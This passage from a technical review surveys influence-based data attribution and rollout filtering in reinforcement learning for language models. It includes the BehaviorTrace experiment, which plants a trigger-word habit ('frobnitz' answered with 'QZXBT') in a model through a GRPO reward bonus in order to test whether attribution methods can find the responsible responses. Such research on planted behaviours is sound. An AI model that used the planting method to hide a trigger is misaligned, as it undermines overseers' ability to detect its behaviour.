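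It doesn't establish that the scores are right for an ordinary PPO round, though. Their formal unit is one use of a record in one minibatch, but a FrozenLake record is used ten times. They also replaced clipping with a smooth penalty, and clipping can make a record's total score far larger than the effect of deleting it. Adam is another reason for caution, because in supervised training with AdamW, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* found rank correlations as low as 0.015 between the plain formula's scores and the measured effects. A single-record test is therefore worth repeating whenever the optimizer or the learning rate changes.

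For a large buffer, one can delete random subsets instead. The experimenter draws, say, 100 subsets and repeats the round once without each. The predicted effect of deleting a subset is the sum of its members' scores, and the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects is called the linear datamodeling score. This test is harder than removing one chosen set because the scores have to rank many arbitrary sets by their effect. In FrozenLake, 100 reruns would take about three minutes. The test assumes that effects add up, so a low correlation can come from bad scores or from strong interactions between records.

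### A planted habit with a known cause

None of these experiments traces a habit that a language model learned through GRPO. Nautiyal built BehaviorTrace, an open set of tests for attribution methods, to cover that case. The experimenter plants a habit, so that it is known which responses caused it, and then checks whether the attribution methods can find those responses.

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples first taught the model the association, since GRPO can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes. Nautiyal then ran 1,000 GRPO steps, each with 16 responses in groups of four. During the first 200 of these steps, each response had a 50 percent chance of being eligible for a bonus, and an eligible response earned 8 extra points if it contained "QZXBT". The responses that earned the bonus are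 the true cases that the methods have to find. Nautiyal repeated the procedure with three seeds in total.

The evidence that those responses caused the habit comes from Nautiyal's earlier retraining experiment. Retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing responses at random had no effect. The bonus was available throughout training there, not just at the start.

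With 20 prompts, those drops amount to seven, three and six answers. Three answers out of 20 would be weak evidence alone, but all three seeds show a drop and the control didn't change, so the bonus very likely strengthened the habit. It wasn't the only cause, since on the first seed the model still produced the word about 65 percent of the time without the rewarded responses, presumably because of the warm-up. The experiment also predates the checks that Nautiyal later introduced to make sure every run started fresh and was complete.

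### Gradient size can look like attribution

In the first test, each method ranked all the responses from the run. The measure was precision. If there are 1,500 true cases, precision is the fraction of the top 1,500 responses that are true cases. At this stage, one gradient was stored per training step, so all 16 responses in a step got the same score.

The main method scored each step by the cosine between its gradient and the gradient of the planted habit. It comes from Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They found that ordinary influence scores give too much weight to examples with large losses, whose gradients are long, and too little to influential examples that the model already predicts well. They therefore scale every gradient to length 1 and compare only directions. Nautiyal also tested TracIn summed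 over saved checkpoints and a TRAK-style method, which corrects for correlations between gradients. The control ranked steps by the length of their gradients, without using a target.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn over checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
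| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Chance level among early steps with a gradient | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

The last three rows keep these results from looking like a success. The cosine method does more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size does about as well as the cosine method, and on two of the three seeds it beats every method that has a target. As the last row shows, someone who knew when the bonus was available would have beaten every method in the table by picking responses at random from that period.

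GRPO's normalization explains why gradient size works. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a simple formula for rewards that are either right or wrong. If $k$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are right, that prompt's contribution to the gradient at the start of a round is

$$g=\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

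Here $\bar s_+$ is the average log-probability gradient of the right responses, $\bar s_-$ is the same average for the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of four, $\sigma$ is 0.5 if two responses are right, 0.433 if one or three are, and zero if all four have the same reward. If a bonus is the only difference in reward between the responses, a bonus of 8 gives the same advantages as a bonus of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size.

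This is why the length of a step's gradient mostly reflects how many of its groups had mixed rewards. The planted bonus often produced such groups. Suppose all four responses in a group contain "QZXBT" and would otherwise earn the same reward. Each has an even chance of being eligible, so the bonus goes to all four or to none only one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the group has mixed rewards and therefore a gradient. After step 200 the bonus is gone, and a group has a gradient only if the ordinary reward differs between its responses. Gradients are therefore longer while the bonus is active, regardless of what the model is learning from it.

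The cosine method has the same problem. If the rollouts within each group all get the same reward, the step's gradient is zero, since this version of GRPO has no KL penalty. A zero gradient has no direction and can't match the target, so the cosine method also separates the steps that trained the model from those that didn't. Among the early steps that did train it, every method was within about 0.03 of chance.

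On the first seed, about 47 percent of the early responses earned the bonus and only half were eligible, so about 94 percent of the eligible ones must have contained "QZXBT". Presumably a similar share of the others did too, which means the bonus was close to random among responses that nearly all contained the word. Only a response's reward, not its text, could show whether it had received the bonus. This is why Nautiyal found that a search for the word, combined with the advantage, nearly reproduces the ground-truth list of cases.

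Nautiyal also included a baseline called "local-buffer", modelled on the framework of Hu and colleagues. It scored exactly zero on all three seeds because it selects only responses from late in training, and all the true cases came from the first 200 steps. Among the early steps, it gave every response the same score and performed exactly at chance. These results therefore don't show that within-round scores fail. A proper test of local attribution would score the 16 responses from one early step against each other, using that step's parameters and advantages.

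### Fluency, and verdicts that change from run to run

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response to tell responses apart. The training logs contained only hashes of the texts, from which the originals can't be recovered, so Nautiyal had the model from step 100 generate new groups of responses. The test was whether a method would rank a response containing "QZXBT" above one in the same group without it. AUC is the fraction of such pairs that the method ranks correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

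By step 100, the word appeared in 91 to 93 percent of responses on two seeds and in 82 percent on the third. Responses without it were unusual, and the model tended to give them a low probability, which makes fluency (the average log-probability per token) a good predictor of whether the word is there. On the third seed, fluency had an AUC of 0.724 and gradient size 0.721, while two versions of the cosine method had 0.669 and 0.652. Fluency also did at least as well as every gradient method on the other two seeds.

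A targeted method has to add something beyond this. Nautiyal used linear regression to remove the part of each score that fluency could predict within a group. The target was now a contrast between two sentences that differed only in the planted word. The table gives the resulting AUCs, with 95 percent intervals for the main set of generated responses. The third column uses a fresh set of responses from the same model.

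| Seed | Cosine, main set | Cosine, fresh set | Gradient size, main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.446 | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.526 | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) | none | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Seed 0 alone would suggest that gradient size identifies the habit and direction doesn't, while seed 1 alone would suggest the opposite. Nautiyal decided in advance that the cosine method would pass if it clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it didn't pass on any seed. Seed 1 came closest, but its interval was 0.152 wide, just over the preset limit of 0.15. On the fresh set of responses from the same model, the result fell to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance.

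The intervals didn't reflect this because they cover only one source of uncertainty. Nautiyal computed them by resampling groups from a single set of responses, so they measure how much the result depends on which of those groups were included. They don't measure how much it would change if the model generated new responses or if training were repeated. The experiment had at most two sets of responses per model, which is too few to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation, but it does show that generating new responses is enough to change the verdict.

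This part of BehaviorTrace tests whether a response's gradient points towards the habit when the response shows it. An influence score multiplies that alignment by the advantage, so if the alignment is mostly noise, the score will be too. This isn't a test of influence scores in the full sense, though, because the new responses never took part in an update and so had no effect on the model to estimate. The label is also different from influence. A response without "QZXBT" that gets a negative advantage can make the word more likely, just as the third record in the four-record example raised the probability of $a$ by lowering that of $b$.

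### What survived at the level of tokens

Nautiyal found one result that held on all three seeds. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone matched a target built from the model's own uses of the word, with cosines of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. The lowest lower bound of the three intervals was 0.104, more than twice the threshold of 0.05 that Nautiyal had set in advance. With a target that put the word at the very start of a reply, the cosines were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111.

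Some similarity between these gradients might be automatic. The model uses one table both to read tokens and to predict them, so any two gradients for predicting "QZXBT" involve the same row. But the shared row can't be the whole explanation, because the target with the word at the start of the reply also involves that row and didn't align. The context seems to matter. Nautiyal calls the result a lead, which seems right. It shows that the direction exists in the gradient of a few tokens, but nobody has yet used such token scores to select responses and confirmed the choice by removing those responses.

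BehaviorTrace used only one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one reinforcement learning algorithm and one planted word, which limits how far its results generalize. Its tests on single responses used new siblings in place of the original rollouts, came from one point in training and covered only the cosine method. The correction for fluency was linear, so it may not have removed a nonlinear dependence. A text search could find the planted word, so we learn little from the experiment about traits such as flattery, for which attribution would be most useful. The results are strong evidence that gradient size and fluency can be mistaken for attribution and that a single run can't be trusted. The evidence that within-round scores fail is weak, because BehaviorTrace never compared such scores with the effect of removing a rollout from its own round.

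### A checklist for one round

The list below combines Nautiyal's recommendations with the removal tests. It applies if the experimenter has saved the round's starting parameters, the optimizer state and the complete buffer, including the texts.

1. Repeat the round with nothing removed and confirm that it ends at the same parameters, apart from rounding. Check the number of rollouts as well. Nautiyal had to discard one run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the data of both.
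2. Compute a separate gradient for each rollout. If the behaviour consists of a few words, score those tokens separately too. Make sure that any shortened gradients still cover the parameters involved, since an early version of BehaviorTrace left them out.
3. Build the target from passages in which the behaviour occurs in the model's own responses, with the original context in front of them.
4. Work out what a random ranking and a perfect ranking would score before deciding what counts as success. In Nautiyal's early steps the two were only about 0.11 apart, so no method could have shown much.
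5. Rank the rollouts by gradient size alone and by average log-probability alone. If either does as well as the influence scores, the target has added nothing.
6. Remove the rollouts that the scores single out and repeat the round. Do the same with several random sets of equal size. In GRPO, treat the siblings' advantages in the same way each time.
7. Measure the target function as well as the test return or the frequency of the behaviour, so that a bad target doesn't look like a bad score.
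8. Delete single rollouts, or many random subsets, and correlate the predicted changes in the target with the measured ones. Without this step, the evidence supports only the set that was removed.
9. Repeat everything on several rounds and training seeds. Where the test uses newly generated responses, generate more than one set from each model. Report every result, because an average over three seeds can hide the fact that they disagree.

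## Using the scores to find out what is going wrong in training

A buffer sorted by influence score is practical to read because one can start with the extremes. When the target is expected return, the lowest-scoring records show what held the policy back in that round. To find what reinforced a particular action, one makes that action the target and reads the highest-scoring records. Hu and colleagues did both for control tasks, and Shu and colleagues read language-model responses in a similar way.

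### Harmful records and wrong advantages

Hu and colleagues examined the 100 lowest-scoring records from round 5 of a FrozenLake run. Many were moves away from the goal with a positive advantage, and others were moves towards it with a negative one. They found much the same in rounds 2 and 10. They also studied MiniGrid, where an agent has to find a goal in an empty room that it can only partly see. The harmful records they identified there showed the agent moving away from the goal, again with positive advantages.

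To measure how wrong the advantages were, they compared each stored advantage $\hat A$ with a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the outcomes of many rollouts:

$$\bar A(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\bar V(s).$$

Here $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the average discounted reward that followed action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar V(s)$ is the average that followed any visit to $s$. A FrozenLake buffer contains many visits to most squares, so computing these averages requires no extra sampling.

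Suppose the agent reaches the goal from a certain square 30% of the time, but only 20% of the time after stepping left. Ignoring the discount, $\bar A$ for stepping left is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$. In one rollout, the agent steps left but still reaches the goal eight moves later. If the value model predicts 0.3 throughout, that step gets an advantage of about $+0.4$, and the update makes a bad move more likely.

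Many of the lowest-scoring records had this kind of sign mismatch, and their errors $|\bar A-\hat A|$ were also large. Hu and colleagues then ranked the records from most to least helpful and found that the product $\bar A\cdot\hat A$ fell steeply along the ranking. The most helpful records therefore had large advantages with the right sign, and the most harmful had large advantages with the wrong sign. (They describe the correlation as strongly negative because rank 1 is the most helpful record. A higher score goes with a higher product.)

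The result is partly built into the score. Consider a policy with separate parameters for every square and two equally likely actions, whose stored advantages on a given square average $+m$ and $-m$. If $n_s$ of the buffer's $n$ records come from that square, half for each action, a record of the first action scores

$$\bar g\cdot g_i=\frac{n_s}{2n}\,\hat A_i\,m$$

against its own buffer. The score is negative exactly when the record's advantage disagrees in sign with the average advantage of the same move on the same square. FrozenLake has four actions and a network that shares parameters between squares, so this is only approximately true there.

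The Monte Carlo comparison is still useful because it suggests that the buffer's average advantages were mostly right, which scoring a buffer against itself can't show. The finding doesn't mean the value model caused every error. In the example above, much of the error comes from one lucky rollout, and even a perfect value model would have left some luck in the advantage.

### Filtering on the advantage error alone

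If wrong advantages explain the harm, filtering on them directly should work without using gradients. Hu and colleagues tried two filters, both limited to records where $\hat A$ and $\bar A$ had opposite signs. One dropped the records with the largest $|\bar A-\hat A|$, and the other dropped those with the most negative product $\hat A\bar A$.

In FrozenLake, both rules closely matched influence filtering in learning speed and final return, and clearly beat ordinary PPO. In MiniGrid, both rules did worse than ordinary PPO, while influence filtering still helped. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Monte Carlo estimates may have been too noisy, because the buffer contains few repeat visits to each state, or that the influence scores may reflect harmful properties of a record besides its advantage error.

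The first explanation is probably a large part of the answer. The room has 36 floor squares, four directions to face and seven actions, or about 1,000 combinations, so each occurs about twice on average in a buffer of 2,048 records. When a combination occurs only once, $\bar Q$ is the outcome of that single rollout and contains the same luck as $\hat A$. The rules then drop records more or less by chance. One could separate the explanations by returning the agent to each state and playing many new rollouts from it. Hu and colleagues consider this infeasible for complex environments in general, but it would be manageable in a room this small.

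They also tested a simple substitute for the scores, a rule that gave records with large one-step surprises $\delta_t$ more weight in training. It nearly matched influence filtering in FrozenLake, a small grid environment, but in LunarLander the agent learned more slowly than with ordinary PPO, and results varied more between runs.

### Wrong advantages in language models

The Monte Carlo comparison covers only FrozenLake, but other experiments show that PPO's value models can be very inaccurate for language models. *VinePPO* (2024) estimated the true value of each reasoning step from 256 sampled continuations and found that the value model often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the sampled value started low and rose to only 65 percent. For most of training, it did about as well as chance at picking the best of five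 possible next steps. *Hista and Numca* (2026) similarly reports that the value model's estimates regularly collapse to a simplistic baseline. Neither experiment computed influence scores, so it has not yet been shown that the worst-scoring responses are the ones with the least accurate advantage estimates.

GRPO uses a group average instead of a value model, but that average is also only an estimate. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time and samples eight responses. Every group that contributes to the update has at least one right answer, so its average is at least 12.5 percent, and the right answer looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO underestimates advantages on very hard prompts and overestimates them on very easy ones.

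With rewards of 0 and 1, these errors change the size of an advantage but not its sign, since a right answer can't fall below its group's average. Graded rewards allow sign errors as well. *CoRPO* (2025) describes how, when a group's responses happen to be poor, one that is worse than the policy's true average can still score above the others and get a positive advantage.

An advantage can also be correct given the reward and still reinforce the wrong behavior. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a reasoned answer. If a model reasons its way to the answer to a four-option question 10 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, it is right 32.5 percent of the time, and fewer than a third of its right answers come from reasoning. If only one answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets a very large advantage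 even if it was a guess.

They replaced GRPO's scaling with one that gives every right answer the same advantage, regardless of the other answers in its group. In a half-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 38.5 to 43.1 percent on four benchmarks with few possible answers and hardly changed on four open-answer benchmarks. This fits the guessing explanation. But DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps the group scaling, reached 42.8 percent on the same few-answer benchmarks, so the gain alone is weak evidence that guesses were the problem.

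A Monte Carlo check of the reward wouldn't identify a lucky guess, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correctly reasoned answer. Someone has to read the response, or compare it with examples of good reasoning.

### What reinforces an action, early and late

Hu and colleagues also followed the highest-scoring records for a single action over a whole run. In Highway, the target was the log-probability of choosing "slower" when close behind another vehicle, a behaviour that became steadily more likely during training. The top records changed in three phases:

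1. At first, they were records of "slower" with a positive advantage, or of other actions with a negative advantage, in almost any traffic situation.
2. Later, the same pairing of action and advantage remained, but the top records came from situations like the target, with the car close behind another.
3. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and noise dominated the ranking.

To measure the change, they treated the positively scored records of a round as points in a graph and connected each to its nearest neighbours. The weight of a connection is $w_{ij}=\exp(-\|e_i-e_j\|^2/\sigma^2)$, where $e_i$ is the fully trained network's internal representation of record $i$, and $\sigma$ is set from the median distance between records. Similar situations therefore have weights near 1. Let $u_i$ be the score of record $i$ divided by the largest score in the round, and let $W$ be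 the total weight of all the connections. The roughness of the round is

$$R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j)^2.$$

Roughness is the average squared difference in score between neighbouring records, with more weight on the most similar pairs. For example, four records might form two pairs, with nearly identical situations within each pair and no neighbours across pairs. If the scores are 1 and 0.9 in one pair and 0.1 and 0 in the other, the roughness is 0.01. If the same four scores are paired as 1 with 0 and 0.9 with 0.1, it is 0.82.

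In Highway, roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low with small fluctuations in the third. Hu and colleagues found the same sequence in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height. Changing the number of neighbours from 20 to 100 made little difference.

They interpret the second phase as the agent learning to generalize across similar situations, but it may be more accurate to say that the agent stops generalizing to dissimilar ones. In the first phase, making "slower" more likely in any traffic also makes it more likely behind another car, probably because the untrained network barely distinguishes one traffic situation from another. Once the network can distinguish them, a record from an open road has little effect on the target.

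The low roughness in the third phase is harder to interpret. It might mean that noise doesn't dominate the scores, since noise would probably make neighbouring records differ more. But it might also result from dividing by the largest score, because a single outlier can then push all the other values close to zero, which lowers the roughness whether or not similar records have similar influence. Plotting the unnormalized scores as well would help to tell these cases apart.

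The evidence covers only one chosen behaviour in each of two simulated tasks, but influence also changes in stages outside reinforcement learning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that influence flips sign and peaks sharply as networks move from one stage of learning to the next, in both a toy model and language models.

Because of these phases, the choice of round matters for diagnosis. If a car learns to brake for no reason, the top records from an early round will mostly show that braking was rewarded somewhere. Records from the middle of training are more likely to show the situations responsible, and records from the end may show nothing useful.

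### Right answers with negative scores

Shu and colleagues wanted to know whether their influence scores pick out bad reasoning that the reward misses. They first read a random tenth of the responses with correct final answers and found three kinds of what they call unfaithful reasoning:

- Flawed logic that happens to give the right answer. One response calculated that a reader had covered "−30 pages" in an hour, then divided the remaining 120 pages by 30 and correctly answered four hours.
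- Nonsensical reasoning. Another response added up the prices at one salon three times and declared it the cheapest of three.
- Skipped steps, where everything stated is correct but an essential part of the working is missing.

GPT-4o then sorted all the correct responses into these categories or labelled their reasoning correct. On a random sample of 100, its labels matched those of human readers 93 percent of the time. The table gives the percentages for mathematics, with negatively scored responses before the slash and positively scored ones after it. The last column is the sum of the other three.

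| Model | Flawed logic | Nonsensical | Skipped steps | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 9.10 / 3.61 | 1.67 / 0.00 | 30.43 / 18.79 | 41.20 / 22.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.53 / 1.84 | 0.49 / 0.00 | 28.10 / 15.34 | 32.12 / 17.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.72 / 0.59 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 25.74 / 13.07 | 27.47 / 13.66 |
| Phi-3-4B | 1.87 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 23.06 / 10.66 | 24.93 / 11.23 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.14 / 0.78 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 27.31 / 11.41 | 29.46 / 12.19 |

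Right answers with negative scores had these problems about twice as often as those with positive scores. The results were similar in physics, where 31 to 42 percent of right answers with negative scores had them, against 14 to 25 percent of those with positive scores. For wrong answers, GPT-4o followed the written steps and checked whether they led to the answer given. Mismatches were rare, occurring in 3.25 percent of Rho-1B's negatively scored responses and 1.05 percent of its positively scored ones. The three largest models had none in mathematics.

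The difference is consistent, but a negative score is a poor detector of bad reasoning. GPT-4o labeled the reasoning as sound in between 59 and 75 percent of the correct mathematics responses with negative scores.

The labels for flawed logic are also less than 93 percent reliable. In all four of the disagreements that Shu and colleagues print, GPT-4o chose "flawed logic" and people chose something else, usually "correct". The category is so rare that a sample of 100 would contain only a few cases, so a large share of the "flawed logic" labels may be wrong.

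Skipped steps account for most of the gap between the two groups, but the choice of target matters a great deal here. Shu and colleagues score each response against human-written solutions that show their working. A right answer usually has a positive advantage, so training on it makes its text more likely, and its score is higher if this also makes the human solutions more likely. This clearly favors responses that set out their steps in the same way over terse ones. In one of the paper's examples of a skipped step, the response sets the discriminant of a quadratic equation to zero and immediately gives the solution, which many teachers would accept.

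Their own follow-up analysis also suggests that the scores reflect both correctness and style. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a response's representation into a few recurring features, on responses from Qwen2.5-3B. The most common features in positively scored responses included step-by-step arithmetic and a final line in the required answer format. The most common features in negatively scored responses included errors, such as taking a percentage of the wrong quantity, but also short calculations with a single concise answer.

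Timing could also produce part of the gap. The analysis pools responses from all of training, and negative scores become more common towards the end. If the models also skip more steps once they know a type of problem well, negative scores and skipped steps would occur together even if the scores were unrelated to reasoning within a round. Comparing responses to the same prompt in the same round would remove this effect. Another useful check is whether response length or average log-probability separates the groups equally well, since Nautiyal found that fluency predicted a planted habit at least as well as the gradient methods did. Rewriting the human solutions in a terse style and seeing which responses' scores change sign would test the target more directly.

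Training on flawed reasoning isn't necessarily harmful, either. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 to 40 percent of correct responses from three language models contained unreliable reasoning, as judged by another model. Penalizing these responses during training made performance on competition mathematics improve more slowly at first but end up higher. The paper's proposed explanation is that a weak model learns from shortcuts to the right answer before it can produce full solutions, but the same shortcuts hold it back later. A positive score for a flawed response early in training may therefore be correct.

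## Removing harmful rollouts in every round

When Hu and colleagues dropped negatively scored records from single rounds and repeated the update, the test return mostly rose. Iterative Influence-Based Filtering (IIF) drops such records in every round of training. The policy produced by each filtered update collects the next buffer, so the improvements can build up over a run.

### The IIF training loop

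One round of IIF works as follows:

1. The frozen policy plays episodes until the buffer is full, and the program computes advantages as in ordinary PPO.
2. The program computes the target's gradient at $\theta_k$ from the same buffer. The target is $f^{\text{return}}$ for control tasks and $f^{\text{seq}}$ for language models.
3. It scores each record by the inner product of the record's PPO gradient with the target's gradient.
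4. Among the records with negative scores, it drops the fraction $p$ with the lowest scores.
5. PPO trains on the remaining records with its usual number of passes.
6. The program empties the buffer, and the updated policy starts the next round.

The fraction $p$ applies only to the negatively scored records. If 1,000 of 2,048 records have negative scores, setting $p=50\%$ drops the 500 with the lowest scores and leaves 1,548 for training.

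Hu and colleagues ran IIF with three seeds on each of six simulated tasks: FrozenLake, MiniGrid, Highway, Acrobot, LunarLander and BipedalWalker. IIF needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match PPO and reached a higher final return in almost every task. Dropping a similar number of records at random did clearly worse than PPO, so the smaller buffer doesn't explain the improvement.

The saving in time ranged from 29 percent in BipedalWalker to 72 percent in MiniGrid. These figures compare the time IIF took to reach PPO's best return with the time of PPO's entire run, so they overstate the saving somewhat if PPO peaked before its last round.

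In the detoxification test, IIF dropped every response with a negative score, about half of each round's data. It matched PPO's reward after 33 percent of the rounds and, because each round was also faster, 17 percent of the time. It reached a higher reward than PPO after 49 percent of the rounds and 25 percent of the time. The fourfold speedup that Hu and colleagues report is for reaching this higher reward.

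They also tested the models on 400 toxic texts from a different dataset and graded the continuations with a different classifier. The filtered model did better there too, so the gain can't come only from learning to fool the classifier that supplied the reward.

### How much to drop

Hu and colleagues tried several values of $p$ in four of the tasks. For each new level of return that PPO reached during training, they calculated how many fewer rounds IIF needed to get there. The table gives the average percentage saved at each value of $p$. The last column is for the value they used in their main experiments.

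| Task | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 50% |
| Acrobot | 29.2 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 50% |
| MiniGrid | 67.5 | 60.3 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 12.5% |
| LunarLander | 28.2 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 12.5% |
| Highway | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| BipedalWalker | – | – | – | – | 6.25% |

They conclude that dropping every negative record is suboptimal because it slowed learning, lowered the final return and made training less stable. The averages support this strongly only for LunarLander. In FrozenLake and Acrobot, dropping every negative record did less than two percentage points worse than the best setting, and in MiniGrid it saved the most rounds. They still chose 12.5 percent for MiniGrid, and that setting did best at PPO's peak return.

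They chose $p$ separately for each task and reported the best result, so the headline figures include some benefit from tuning. Finding a good value for a new task would take several runs. Starting at 12.5 percent seems sensible, since it saved at least 23 percent of the rounds in each of the four tasks.

### Why removing more harm can help less

Hu and colleagues suggest that dropping all the negative records does worse because the influence of a set of records isn't the sum of their individual influences. They cite *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which studies how to find the set of training examples whose removal would change a model most. The usual method scores each example separately and picks those with the highest scores. That paper proves that this method can fail even in linear regression, and even when every individual score is exact.

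One cause is cancellation, where removing two examples together has less effect than removing one of them. Suppose a policy has one parameter $x$, which starts at 0, and the policy's return falls as the squared distance between $x$ and 1 grows. The good records in a buffer push $x$ up by 1.4 in total, and two bad records each push it down by 0.4.

| Records dropped | Final $x$ | Squared distance from the best value |
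|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| One bad record | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both bad records | 1.4 | 0.16 |

Both bad records have negative scores at the start, and dropping either one improves the update. After the first is dropped, the second keeps the policy from overshooting, so dropping it too cancels the whole gain.

The opposite can happen with records that resemble each other. In linear regression, if the data contain $c$ identical copies of an example, removing all of them has

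$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here $h$ is the leverage of each copy, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example determines the model's prediction at its own position. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, removing all four has 16 times the effect of removing one, because the remaining copies hold the fit in place until the last one goes. *Most Influential Subset Selection* calls this amplification.

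Near-copies of rollouts are common in reinforcement learning. *SALT* (2026) finds that the gradients of GRPO responses lie in a small number of directions throughout training and largely cancel each other. Sampling more responses per prompt added fewer and fewer independent directions. A single response's score is therefore a poor guide to the effect of filtering out all responses like it.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* recommends removing one example at a time and rescoring the rest after each removal, which accounts for interactions between examples in linear regression. In IIF, rescoring would change nothing as long as the target and the advantages stay fixed, because IIF computes every gradient at $\theta_k$. The interactions appear only once the parameters move, so capturing them would require repeating at least part of the update.

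The problem may often be small in practice. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) solves the selection problem exactly for a class of regression problems. On datasets from economics, biology and other fields, greedy selection usually came close to the largest possible effect, although it often chose different examples. But it failed persistently on data from a trial in Mongolia, and one such failure in a clinical or field trial would be enough to undermine a conclusion.

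Two simpler causes could also explain why dropping every record with a negative score hurt in LunarLander. Many scores are close to zero, where noise determines the sign, so the filter discards many harmless records. Dropping records also shrinks the buffer, which means fewer gradient steps. Hu and colleagues didn't separate these causes from non-additivity. One could do so by keeping the number of gradient steps constant and comparing the sum of the dropped records' scores with the measured effect of dropping them all.

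### Filters for language models

Later methods keep the basic loop but change the target, the rule for dropping responses, or both.

| Method | Training algorithm | What it drops | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIF | PPO | Every negative response in the language-model test | Matched PPO in a third of the rounds |
| I-PPO | PPO | Every negative response; reweights the rest | Significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons |
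| InfOES | PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ | The lowest-scoring 15 percent | 15 to 38 percent fewer steps |
| DTV | PPO, GRPO, DPO | Every unit with a negative score | 0.548 accuracy on GSM8K, against 0.483 for GRPO |

I-PPO, the method of Shu and colleagues, scores responses against human-written solutions. It drops responses with negative scores and weights each remaining one by its score divided by the average score of those that remain. If two responses remain with scores of 3 and 1, their weights are 1.5 and 0.5.

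The weighting strongly favours large advantages. Doubling a response's advantage doubles its policy gradient and roughly doubles its score, so its contribution to the update roughly quadruples. A response with a badly overestimated advantage is amplified in the same way if its score is positive. Even so, when Shu and colleagues removed the weights in a test on a one-billion-parameter model, performance fell.

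The 45 comparisons cover five models, three datasets and three measures of accuracy. On grade-school mathematics with LLaMA-3-8B, the share of sampled answers that were correct rose from 55.7 percent with PPO to 68.3 percent with I-PPO. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose only from 87.6 to 90.4 percent. The filter mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

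The significance tests use standard errors from five runs of the trained model. These appear to be repeated evaluations of one model rather than five training runs, so they would leave out the variation between training seeds. That variation can be large, as it was with Nautiyal's planted habit. The human solutions also give I-PPO information that PPO lacks. A fairer control would give PPO these solutions as supervised training examples, to show how much of the gain comes from filtering.

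I-PPO stops training when no response in the buffer has a positive score. Shu and colleagues describe this as built-in early stopping, and it made their runs considerably shorter. At that point, no update from the current responses is expected to make the human solutions more likely, but the policy might still be able to earn more reward or solve more problems in a different style.

InfOES, from Gong and colleagues, also works with GRPO and REINFORCE++, which also has no value model. The paper is inconsistent about its filtering threshold of 0.15. The pseudocode keeps responses that score above 0.15, but according to the text, the threshold means dropping the lowest-scoring 15 percent in each round. The second reading is almost certainly right, because the plot comparing thresholds runs from 0 to 100 percent. On that reading, InfOES can keep responses with negative scores in a bad round and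 drop responses with positive scores in a good one.

Gong and colleagues tested InfOES with two models, three algorithms, three prompt datasets and two goals, harmlessness and helpfulness. The average test reward was higher with InfOES in 34 of the 36 combinations. InfOES matched the best result of ordinary training in 15.1 to 37.7 percent fewer steps, though they measured progress on only 64 test prompts. In a timed run with PPO, it reduced total training time from 414 to 367 minutes.

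The gains were largest on a mixture of prompts about safety, conversation, mathematics and programming. Part of that gain probably comes from specialization. If the goal is harmlessness, the filter can drop responses to mathematics problems, which leaves more of the update for harmlessness. The test reward measures only the chosen goal, so it wouldn't reveal a loss of mathematical ability.

The main measure of success also comes from a reward model. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses too, and InfOES did better than the other selection methods. But those comparisons don't include PPO trained on all the data, so the evidence that InfOES improves on ordinary training comes from the reward model.

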